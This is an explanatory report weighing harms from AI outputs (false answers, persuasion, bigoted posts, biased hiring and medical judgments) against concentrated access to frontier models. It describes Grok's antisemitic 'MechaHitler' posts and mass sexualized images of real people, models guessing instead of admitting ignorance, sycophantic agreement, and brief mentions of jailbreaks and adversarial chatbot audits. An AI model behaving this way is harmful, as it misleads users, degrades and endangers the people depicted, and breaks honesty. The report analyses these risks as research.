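# How harmful AI outputs compare with concentrated access to frontier AI as risks

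## What are the two risks being compared?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models can harm people through the content they produce. They can also shift power towards the few organizations that hold the most capable models. Researchers, companies and governments worry about both risks, but they have limited money and attention and disagree about which should come first. The two risks have little in common, as an example of each shows.

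In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and put two blog posts and two fake research papers about it online. One of the papers stated that the whole thing was made up. By April 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing bixonimania as a real condition, and OpenAI's ChatGPT was advising users on whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were replies to questions about discolored eyelids that didn't mention bixonimania. Millions of people turn to chatbots, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, so a false claim of this kind can reach a very large audience.

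Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic launched in spring 2026, raises a different worry. It is unusually good at finding flaws in software. By Anthropic's account, it had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws still unknown to the software's makers. The general public could not use the model. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page on the launch, names eleven outside partners with access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 further organizations. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one source said the US National Security Agency was among the unnamed users, and the agency's British counterparts said they could use the model through the UK's AI Security Institute.

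Any harm the chatbots did came from people believing their wrong answers. Mythos Preview can cause concern even when it works exactly as its developer intends, because those with access to it can do something that everyone else cannot.

Output harm is harm from the content a model produces: false statements, bigoted content and biased judgments about people. Access concentration means that a few firms or governments can use AI capabilities that others cannot. These capabilities mostly belong to frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time.

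These definitions are not quite parallel, because output harm is already a harm, while access concentration is a condition that may lead to harm and may also do some good. For instance, a holder may abuse the capability, or defenders may repair flaws before attackers find them. Anyone who ranks the two therefore has to say which harms they expect concentrated access to cause, and how likely those harms are.

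### Where the two risks sit in the AI Risk Repository

People who write about AI risks often use terms inconsistently. To bring some order to this, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 74 existing frameworks for classifying AI risks, extracted 1,725 risks from them, and sorted these into seven domains and 24 narrower categories. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hosts the resulting database. Five of the categories matter most for this comparison.

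| Category | What it covers | Which risk it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Unequal treatment of people or groups, and unfair portrayals of them | Output harm |
| 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | Hate speech, violent or sexual material, dangerous advice | Output harm, in part |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | Systems that work less well for some groups than for others | Output harm |
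| 3.1 False or misleading information | Falsehoods that AI systems generate or spread inadvertently | Output harm |
| 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | Power and resources that gather with those who own or can use powerful AI | Access concentration, in part |

Category 3.1 covers false information that AI produces or spreads inadvertently. Slattery and colleagues list several causes: errors in the training text, outdated knowledge, randomness in how a model picks its next word, and later training that encourages it to agree with the user. Propaganda, in which people use AI to deceive deliberately, is a separate category, 4.1. The same false sentence can belong to either category, depending on whether anyone meant to spread it. Bixonimania is a borderline case. The researchers deliberately planted the falsehood as a test, but the companies behind the chatbots had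 no wish to pass it on, so the chatbots' part counts as false information under 3.1.

Offensive speech and biased decisions are also different harms, although both are often called "bias". Models learn from internet text, some of it hateful, and can reproduce what they have learned. That harms the person who reads the output and the group it demeans. A biased decision harms the person being judged, who may never see the output. Slattery and colleagues give the examples of a lender that wrongly rejects a mortgage application, an employer that passes over a qualified candidate, and a police force that arrests the wrong person after a mistaken identification. The output may be only a score or a name, so a filter that looks for slurs would miss it. Unequal performance is even harder to spot in a single answer. A model that has learned mostly from a few languages works less well for speakers of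 other languages, and this only shows when someone compares results across groups.

Category 1.2 covers pornography, profanity and encouragement to commit crimes as well as bigotry. Category 6.1 (power centralization) includes access concentration, but it is an even looser match because it also includes the unequal sharing of AI's benefits. Slattery and colleagues list paywalls, poor internet connections and a lack of suitable hardware as sources of that inequality. Someone who cannot afford a subscription therefore falls under 6.1, even though the developer would gladly sell them one. As worded, the category also covers a company that grows enormously rich and influential from a model that anyone can use.

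The category also leaves out some harms people fear from access concentration. If a government used an exclusive model to attack another country's power grid, that harm would most naturally fall under cyberattacks and weapons, which is category 4.2 in the paper and 4.3 in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the database's public page. Mass surveillance is mainly listed under 4.1. An expert's rating of power centralization is therefore only a rough substitute for a rating of access concentration, because it includes some things that have little to do with access and may leave out some of the worst things that exclusive access could make possible.

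### How a developer restricts a model

Access to a model usually comes in degrees. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, break it down into what a developer shares (the outputs, the code, the trained parameters), what people may do with it (query it, inspect it, train it further), and who those people are. They could include company staff, governments, trusted auditors and business partners, researchers and the general public. A developer can give each group a different kind of access to the same underlying model.

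A restricted version is a model that the developer offers to the public with some capabilities blocked, refused or removed, while other users have fuller access. Developers can combine several methods of restricting a model.

Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer further trains a model that already has the capability on examples of declining dangerous requests, which makes it likely to refuse similar ones. Much of the underlying knowledge usually remains, however, and a user may still get at it with a cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak). In 2024, Kembery and colleagues judged most leading models easy to jailbreak with text alone.

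Filters work outside the model. One checks the user's request before the model receives it, and another checks the answer before the user sees it. When a filter detects a forbidden subject, the system can block the exchange or hand the request to another model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 does not respond to certain queries about cybersecurity and biology, and that Opus 4.8 handles them instead. Mythos 5 is a version of Fable 5 without some of these safeguards, which Anthropic intended for a more limited group of institutions.

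In account vetting, the developer checks who a customer is and what they want the model for, then lifts some safeguards for those it approves. This arrangement, called trusted access, gives vetted users capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. It leaves the developer with considerable discretion, since the full capability exists and the company chooses who may use it.

In a delayed release, selected users get the model before the public does. Their advantage depends on how long the delay lasts and what they can do in that time. A few weeks may be enough to repair or exploit a known software flaw.

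Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, before or without public release. Slattery and colleagues treat a model as deployed only once end users have it, so they would classify harm from internal deployment as "pre-deployment".

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. This spreads access widely, but the developer cannot recall the copies or see how people use them.

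### What a ranking can measure

The Repository sorts risks without ranking them. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or how severe each one is. To put output harm and access concentration in order, a researcher has to choose some quantity to compare them by, and there are several candidates:

- Probability is how likely a harm is to occur within a stated period.
- Severity is how bad the harm is if it does occur.
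- The number affected is how many people the harm reaches, including those who each suffer only a little.
- Reversibility is how far people can undo the harm, or the condition that led to it.
- Tractability is how much of the risk a given amount of effort would remove.
- Neglect is how little work, money or law the risk attracts for its size.

Researchers often combine probability and severity. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did so in a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. Each expert took a category from the Repository and spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how much harm they expected over the next five years. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the shares that an expert gives to the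 five levels, the expected severity is

1·*p*₁ + 2·*p*₂ + 3·*p*₃ + 4·*p*₄ + 5·*p*₅.

An expert who puts all their probability on the middle level gets an average of 3, and so does an expert who splits it evenly between negligible and catastrophic. Because the average doesn't show this difference, Saeri and colleagues report the probability of catastrophe separately.

The scale covers ten areas of harm. For physical harm, "substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties and "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths. For financial loss, the threshold for catastrophe was 100 billion dollars. Other areas, such as privacy and democratic norms, have no natural unit, so the scale describes their levels in words. Toxic content and differential treatment are among the ten areas, so the scale covers much of the harm from outputs directly. Harm from concentrated access has to be counted under areas such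 as democratic norms, civil rights or physical harm.

The remaining quantities are harder to find in the data. Saeri and colleagues asked how vulnerable various groups and industries are, defining vulnerability as a mix of exposure (how much a group deals with or depends on AI) and sensitivity (how much it would suffer if the harm occurred). Vulnerability is related to the number of people affected but does not measure it. They did not ask which remedies would work, and they say their priorities leave out tractability. They also did not have experts rate reversibility, although one participant remarked that power centralization reinforces itself and would be hard to reverse with technical measures alone. Reversibility can also count against wide access, because developers cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it.

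The MIT AI Risk Initiative has tried a simple measure of neglect. It used a language model to check a collection of AI governance documents against the Repository's categories, then counted how many documents cover each category. This count measures how often lawmakers and officials write about a risk, which may differ from how much they do about it.

All of these quantities depend on a baseline. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Anyone could read the sham papers on bixonimania online, and some scientists cited them, so the chatbots' marginal contribution is the people who came to believe in the disease because a chatbot described it. For a model that finds software flaws, the baseline is what skilled people can find with the tools they already have. Exclusive access to such a model must also be compared with access to the best model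 that everyone else can use. If that model finds most of the same flaws, exclusive access gives its holders little advantage.

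## How much harm do models' false statements do?

A false answer does harm only if someone reads it, believes it and acts on it. Researchers have often tested how many falsehoods chatbots state and have run large experiments on how conversations with models change opinions, but they have little data on what people do afterwards. The expert panel of Saeri and colleagues nevertheless put false information among the five most severe AI risks, although the severity depends heavily on those actions, which are the hardest part to measure.

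### Why models state falsehoods

A language model learns by predicting text that people have written, and some of that text is wrong. If a myth appears often enough, the model learns to repeat it. But cleaner text would not solve the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model will produce some falsehoods whenever it cannot tell incorrect statements from facts. For example, any date looks plausible as an obscure person's birthday, and unless the training text gives the right one often enough, the model has no pattern from which to work it out.

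The model could still answer that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, blame the way developers grade models for the fact that it often guesses instead. Most of the standard tests, or benchmarks, award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Suppose instead that a wrong answer cost a point. A guess with probability *p* of being right would then earn, on average,

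*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

so guessing would pay only when *p* was above one half. Kalai and colleagues want the field to change the scoring of its leading benchmarks. Adding more tests for hallucinations, the usual name for these confident errors, would leave the incentive to guess in place.

Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers. Raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and they prefer answers that agree with them, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). Training on such ratings can make a model sound too confident or accept a mistake in the user's question. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also describes a mathematical proof that no language model can avoid falsehoods on every possible input, which would mean that developers can reduce the problem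 but never remove it. They can probably reduce it further, because the same paper cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. On multiple-choice questions, these models' confidence roughly matches how often they are right.

Many assistants can now search the web, which helps with recent events but also exposes them to material that propagandists planted. *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims online, gives the example of the pro-Russian Pravda network. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, many of them AI-generated, to spread 207 false claims. Such sites can serve their owners' purposes with hardly any human readers, as long as assistants retrieve them. The danger is greatest during fast-moving events, when false claims spread before reporters have published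 an accurate account (NewsGuard, 2025). NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a similar finding by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when dubious sources are common and reliable ones are scarce.

In September 2026, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) found that chatbots were still passing on material from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026). Material from these outlets isn't necessarily false, so the finding shows which sources chatbots use but doesn't measure how often they make false statements.

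### How often assistants get the news wrong

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest tests of how AI assistants answer questions about the news, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them, and found at least one significant problem in 45%.

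A smaller share of answers, 20%, contained significant inaccuracies, including altered quotations. Poor sourcing was the most common problem. In 31% of answers, the assistant cited pages that did not support its claims, cited nothing, or described its sources in ways that were wrong or impossible to check. The questions also differed widely in difficulty. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, a fast-moving story, but in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

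The organizers took their questions from real audience searches and did not select hard ones, so these rates should be closer to everyday experience than rates from a test designed to make assistants fail. They may understate the problems, because the organizers had to settle the questions well in advance and so included few breaking stories. On the other hand, each prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Few users would do that, and it may have caused some of the sourcing problems. The broadcasters also compete with assistants for audiences, so they have an interest in the result.

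The assistants improved between the two rounds of research, with the share of answers to the BBC's own questions that had significant problems falling from 51% to 37%. During the second round, ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already replaced when the report came out. There is little evidence of what has happened since. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish organization that studies newspaper readership presented a replication with similar results in January 2026. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing its 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

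NewsGuard's audits are more frequent and much more adversarial. Its analysts pick ten false claims already circulating and ask each chatbot about every claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the model's safeguards (*AI False Claims Monitor*). In August 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated the false claim in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier (*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025).

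The headline leaves out refusals, which fell from 31% of prompts in August 2024 to none a year later, mainly because the chatbots had gained web search. As refusals fell, the share of responses that correctly debunked the claim rose from 51% to 65%, and the share that were false rose from 18% to 35%. The chatbots still became less reliable, because the false share of the prompts they answered rose from about 26% to 35%.

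These percentages are a doubtful guide to ordinary use. A chatbot that writes propaganda on request has not misled the person who asked for it, so this belongs more with deliberate disinformation than with false information in the Repository's sense. NewsGuard defends the hostile prompts because some users do have an agenda. That is a good reason to test such prompts, but it doesn't show that they make up a third of what people ask. The samples are also small. The 10% error rate that The Decoder gives for Claude in August 2025 is three answers out of 30. Comparing one August with another can mislead too, because the average changes sharply from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the combined rate of false claims and refusals at 25%, after 40% in June. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it uses the 35% figure to promote its own AI answer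 service.

The audits became quarterly in 2026. In January, 11 chatbots repeated false claims in more than 28% of cases, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard repeated the audit in May but left the overall rate out of its public summary. Chatbots probably perform better in English than in some other languages. *AI Misinformation Monitor*, an audit in seven languages by Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), found that chatbots repeated a false claim or failed to answer more than half the time in Russian and Chinese.

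None of these tests shows whether people would have been better informed without the chatbot. NPR came closer in July 2026, when it worked with NewsGuard to compare AI tools with ordinary search engines. They wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. Six popular chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The chatbots also failed less often than the search engines, even though NPR scored the search engines leniently, counting a page of results as a failure only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood.

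The AI summaries that now appear above search results did worse, failing to challenge the false story more often than the ordinary links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that such questions are rare in practice and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context. On this evidence, the marginal risk depends on the product, since someone who moves from a search engine to a chatbot may see fewer of these falsehoods, while someone who reads only the summary may see more.

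### From a false answer to a false belief

Test results cannot show how many false answers people read. Researchers would need a representative sample of real conversations to measure that, and the companies hold those conversations. Surveys give a rough idea of the audience. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that 10% of respondents get news from chatbots, according to Advanced Television. The figure in the 2025 edition was 7%. AI summaries also reach many people who never chose to use a chatbot, and Google's users cannot switch these summaries off.

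Few readers check what chatbots tell them. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. The links may not help those who do. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* describes how Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the day's news every day for a month. They gave him 839 web addresses, of which 311 led to a real article, and only 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's description. Journalists in the EBU study sometimes needed several hours to check one answer. Just over a third of British adults told the BBC that they completely trust AI to summarize information accurately.

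General trust is different from believing a particular falsehood. The best evidence on how a conversation affects beliefs comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a model that the researchers had instructed to argue for one side. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation.

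The models moved opinions by about 8 points on a 100-point scale when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by almost 11 when told to supply facts and evidence. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, so experiments where people only read AI text may underestimate AI's influence. Between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained a month later.

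Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods which made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. This doesn't prove that falsehoods persuade better than truths, because the persuasive models mostly made more factual claims too. A recent version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. A model that makes more claims may run out of true ones. Either way, a developer or campaign that trains a model only to persuade should expect it to become less truthful.

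The same experiments are relevant to concentrated access, because persuasion would be a source of exclusive power if only the largest models were good at it. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation, but special training had a larger effect. A small open-weight model, of a kind that can often run on a laptop, gained about 3 points when a second model selected its most persuasive replies. That made it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

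A later set of studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared AI with 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. The researchers then measured an action, which few studies do, by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate some of it to charity. AI raised the share they gave by 21.3 percentage points, compared with 6 to 7 for the canvassers. So a conversation with a model can change what people do with real money, at least when the sum is small and they decide straight afterwards.

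Models can also talk people out of false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, in which more than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers had told the model to argue against the theory. Belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found none false. Whether persuasive models leave the public better or worse informed therefore depends on what they argue for and how accurate they are.

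In all these experiments, the models were instructed to persuade, but most false answers arise without such instructions. Nobody had told the chatbots to convince people that bixonimania was real. Readers may believe a wrong date or an invented disease more readily than a political argument because they have no prior opinion to defend. Alternatively, such errors may leave no impression on them, and the experiments don't show which is the case.

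### Documented injuries and losses

A few cases link a model's statements to actual harm. In August 2025, doctors described in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* a 60-year-old man who had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital. The poisoning is well established, but the chatbot's part in it is less certain because the doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT a similar question, it named bromide as a substitute for chloride and gave no specific health warning.

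Evidence from the law is clearer because courts keep records of what people submit. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. In Australia, Deloitte agreed in 2025 to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report that contained invented references. The company acknowledged using AI on the report.

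Other claims remain allegations. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI summary included the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and that customers canceled contracts as a result. The families of several people who killed themselves after long exchanges with ChatGPT have also sued OpenAI, but their main complaint is that the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. The Repository would place most of that under toxic content.

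The established cases are small, and none comes close to the "catastrophic" level on Saeri and colleagues' severity scale. The record is surely incomplete, because someone who takes bad advice and becomes ill may never mention the chatbot to a doctor. But an expert who expects false information to cause a catastrophe must have some wider mechanism in mind, such as the gradual breakdown of a shared understanding of facts, and the individual cases provide no direct evidence of that.

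### Does it matter how many falsehoods there are?

Some researchers doubt that AI will make people much more misinformed. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that the supply of false content was never the main constraint. The internet already held far more misinformation than anyone could read, and a small minority of people, who often went looking for it, consumed most of it. They expected new falsehoods to compete for the same limited attention, and better-made fakes to add little because crude ones already worked on people who wanted to believe them. They also argued that there was little evidence that messages tailored to individuals had large effects.

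Later findings have supported parts of this. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay's 2025 review of the evidence on elections, found little sign that AI had swung the 2024 elections, though many commentators had predicted it would. Persuading large numbers of voters is hard by any method. Hackenburg and colleagues also found in experiments that tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

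Their other results are harder to reconcile with the sceptics' view. Movements of 8 to 11 points are large for political persuasion. The researchers did pay people to talk to a model, which removed the problem of getting their attention that defeats most propaganda. However, participants had to complete only two exchanges to receive their fee, and the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. A hostile campaign may still find it difficult to get people to start a political conversation with its chatbot. But if an assistant that people already use for other things slanted its answers, it would have their attention from the start.

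The argument about demand also applies better to propaganda than to honest mistakes. People who share a conspiracy theory often want it to be true, but someone who asks a chatbot about discolored eyelids has no reason to prefer a made-up disease to the real cause. The supply of false answers matters directly in this case, because the user accepts whatever the chatbot says.

Another reply to the sceptics is that a popular assistant that has learned a falsehood can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. By contrast, one newspaper's mistake may never reach readers of other papers, and rival journalists can correct it. Switching to a competing assistant may not help, because it may make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of more than 350 models by Elliot Kim and colleagues,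 found that when two models both answered a question wrongly on one set of test questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Correlation can also help the public. When NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, all six chatbots corrected the false premise, since Russia had shelled it. A company can also fix a false answer for all its users at once. After NPR shared Bing's failures with Microsoft, those searches no longer produced an AI summary. This only works for errors that somebody notices and reports, and a false claim is harder for outsiders to notice in a private conversation than in a newspaper.

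## How much harm do bigoted outputs and biased judgments do?

Hateful posts, unlike false answers, can do harm even if nobody believes them. The worst ones are easy to recognize, so they reach the news within hours. Biased judgments rarely make the news, and most of the evidence about them comes from researchers' tests.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" (PinkNews, *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts*, 2025). Grok answers users publicly on X, Musk's social network, so people who had never asked it anything could read the posts.

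According to JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic, violent content*, xAI blamed a software update that was live for 16 hours and said the underlying model was not the cause. The update had put an outdated instruction into Grok's system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. This led Grok to copy the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*). Musk said Grok had been too compliant and too easy for users to manipulate. The two explanations can both be true, since some users did bait Grok. But users had baited it before, and xAI's update was what changed in July.

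xAI deleted the posts, restricted Grok to replying with images for a while, apologized and promised to publish the new system prompt. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdoğan, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission over remarks about Polish politicians. The affair did not put off the US Department of Defense, which announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million less than a week after the posts. There is no reliable count of the posts or of the people who read them, so nobody can say how much harm they did.

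### Sexualized images of real people

Grok's next scandal was much larger and had identifiable victims. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok alter a photograph of a real person by typing a few words. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that many used it to undress people, including children, or put them in sexual poses.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualized and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the group extrapolated that figure from about a hundred images in its sample. It also counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualized, so some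 of the images may have been legal. The New York Times, using a different method, estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. Either estimate is far higher than the number people had been posting on X using photo-editing software, so Grok's marginal contribution was probably large.

The company had done little to prevent this. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. X at first held users responsible and warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)). Later in January it announced that it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Reuters then found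 that Grok was still sexualizing pictures of people, even when users said the people pictured had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

Canada's privacy commissioner ruled in June 2026 that X and xAI had broken the country's privacy law. The commissioner rejected the companies' argument that the users who wrote the prompts were responsible (Mondaq's *Who Is Responsible When AI Is Misused?*). Other regulators have been slower. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X in January and could fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In October Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken the law. It also said gaps in the law kept it from investigating images made in the separate Grok app, although the company had agreed to some restrictions there. The European Commission's case was still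 open when Vergnolle wrote about it in December.

In the Repository, child sexual abuse material counts as toxic content, but the creation of humiliating or sexual imagery appears under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. An expert who rated toxic content may therefore have left out most of the Grok images.

### Tests of unequal treatment

Researchers usually test whether a model treats people unequally by giving it the same case more than once and changing a single detail, such as a name that suggests the person's race or sex. If the answers differ consistently, that detail must be the reason.

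In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, a 2024 study that became a standard reference, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked for judgments about the writer. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard American English. When the question mentioned race openly, newer models described Black people in mostly positive terms. Training on human ratings had taught them to avoid offensive statements but had not removed the prejudice about dialect.

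Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that rank résumés by how well they match a job description. They put names associated with Black or white men and women on more than 500 real résumés. The models significantly favored white-associated names in 85.1% of the statistical tests and female-associated names in 11.1%. These percentages measure how consistently the models leaned in one direction, not how many applicants would have lost an interview.

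In 2025, Jiafu An and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower ones. If an employer hired everyone above a certain score, the differences would change a candidate's chances by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

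Other tests from 2025 found biases in a different direction. David Rozado asked 22 models to choose between a man and a woman for jobs in 70 professions, swapping the names between the two résumés so qualifications could not explain the result. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. They also chose whichever candidate came first in the prompt more than 60% of the time. That preference is arbitrary, but it doesn't disadvantage any particular group if the order is random.

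Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks added realistic details to hiring prompts, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Models that had looked fair in simpler tests now showed differences of up to 12% in interview rates, favoring Black over white candidates and women over men. A short instruction to avoid bias no longer solved the problem. The models could also infer a candidate's race from clues such as the college they attended, and their written reasoning showed no sign of the bias. Karvonen and Marks reduced the differences to below 2.5% by editing the models' internal representations of race and sex, which an employer cannot do with a model it can use only through a developer's service.

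Hiring is the most studied case, but similar problems occur in medicine. Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in many versions that differed only in the patient's social background. The models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. For some groups of gay and transgender patients, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary.

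The direction of bias in language models depends on the model, the prompt and the task. Black men did badly in An's tests but well in those of Karvonen and Marks. Developers have also replaced most of the models tested, so the effect sizes may no longer hold. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) argues that a model may frame candidates differently according to their names even when it only summarizes their résumés, and that this makes the resulting hiring decisions unstable.

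### Do people correct a biased model?

A biased model can sway hiring even when the employer leaves the final decision to a person. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Caliskan and two colleagues had 528 people choose between equally qualified candidates for 16 occupations. Some saw recommendations that the researchers had designed to imitate a biased model. People who worked alone or with an unbiased model selected all racial groups at equal rates. When the model favored one group, people favored it too, up to 90% of the time. Some followed the biased recommendations even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

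Professional recruiters may also defer to AI, even though most have more experience than the participants in such experiments. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which experienced recruiters who were skeptical of AI still tended to accept its feedback when its recommendations were inconsistent.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching by hand, AI matching, and a mixture of the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer to both sexes than the lists from AI alone, and more deliberation led to fairer results. An employer who buys a model to save time may therefore lose the deliberation that would have corrected the model's bias.

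There is also evidence that automation can reduce bias. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a 2022 field study in which a simple language model screened résumés, and the gap between men and women in interview invitations was almost two-thirds smaller than when recruiters did the screening. Whether a model makes hiring more or less fair depends on how biased the earlier human decisions were.

### How small differences add up

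A difference of two percentage points sounds minor. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that employers use a screening model on a million applications from one group. A fair model would select 20% of them, but this one selects 18%. The group loses

1,000,000 × (0.20 − 0.18) = 20,000 selections.

No single applicant could notice this, because even the fair model would have rejected 80 of every 100. A small employer couldn't either. An auditor would need about 6,000 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap with a standard statistical test. Under a traditional American rule of thumb, a group's selection rate is suspicious if it is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. If the highest rate is 20%, the 18% rate here is nine-tenths of it, so the model would pass.

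The 20,000 selections amount to fewer than 20,000 lost jobs, because one person may send dozens of applications and most candidates who get an interview don't get the job. If the number of interviews is fixed, candidates from other groups get those places, so the harm lies in the unfairness and in who bears it.

Human employers already discriminate. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies and reported in 2022 that a distinctively Black name reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. That is almost exactly the gap in the illustration, so a model with that bias might leave the average applicant no worse off than before.

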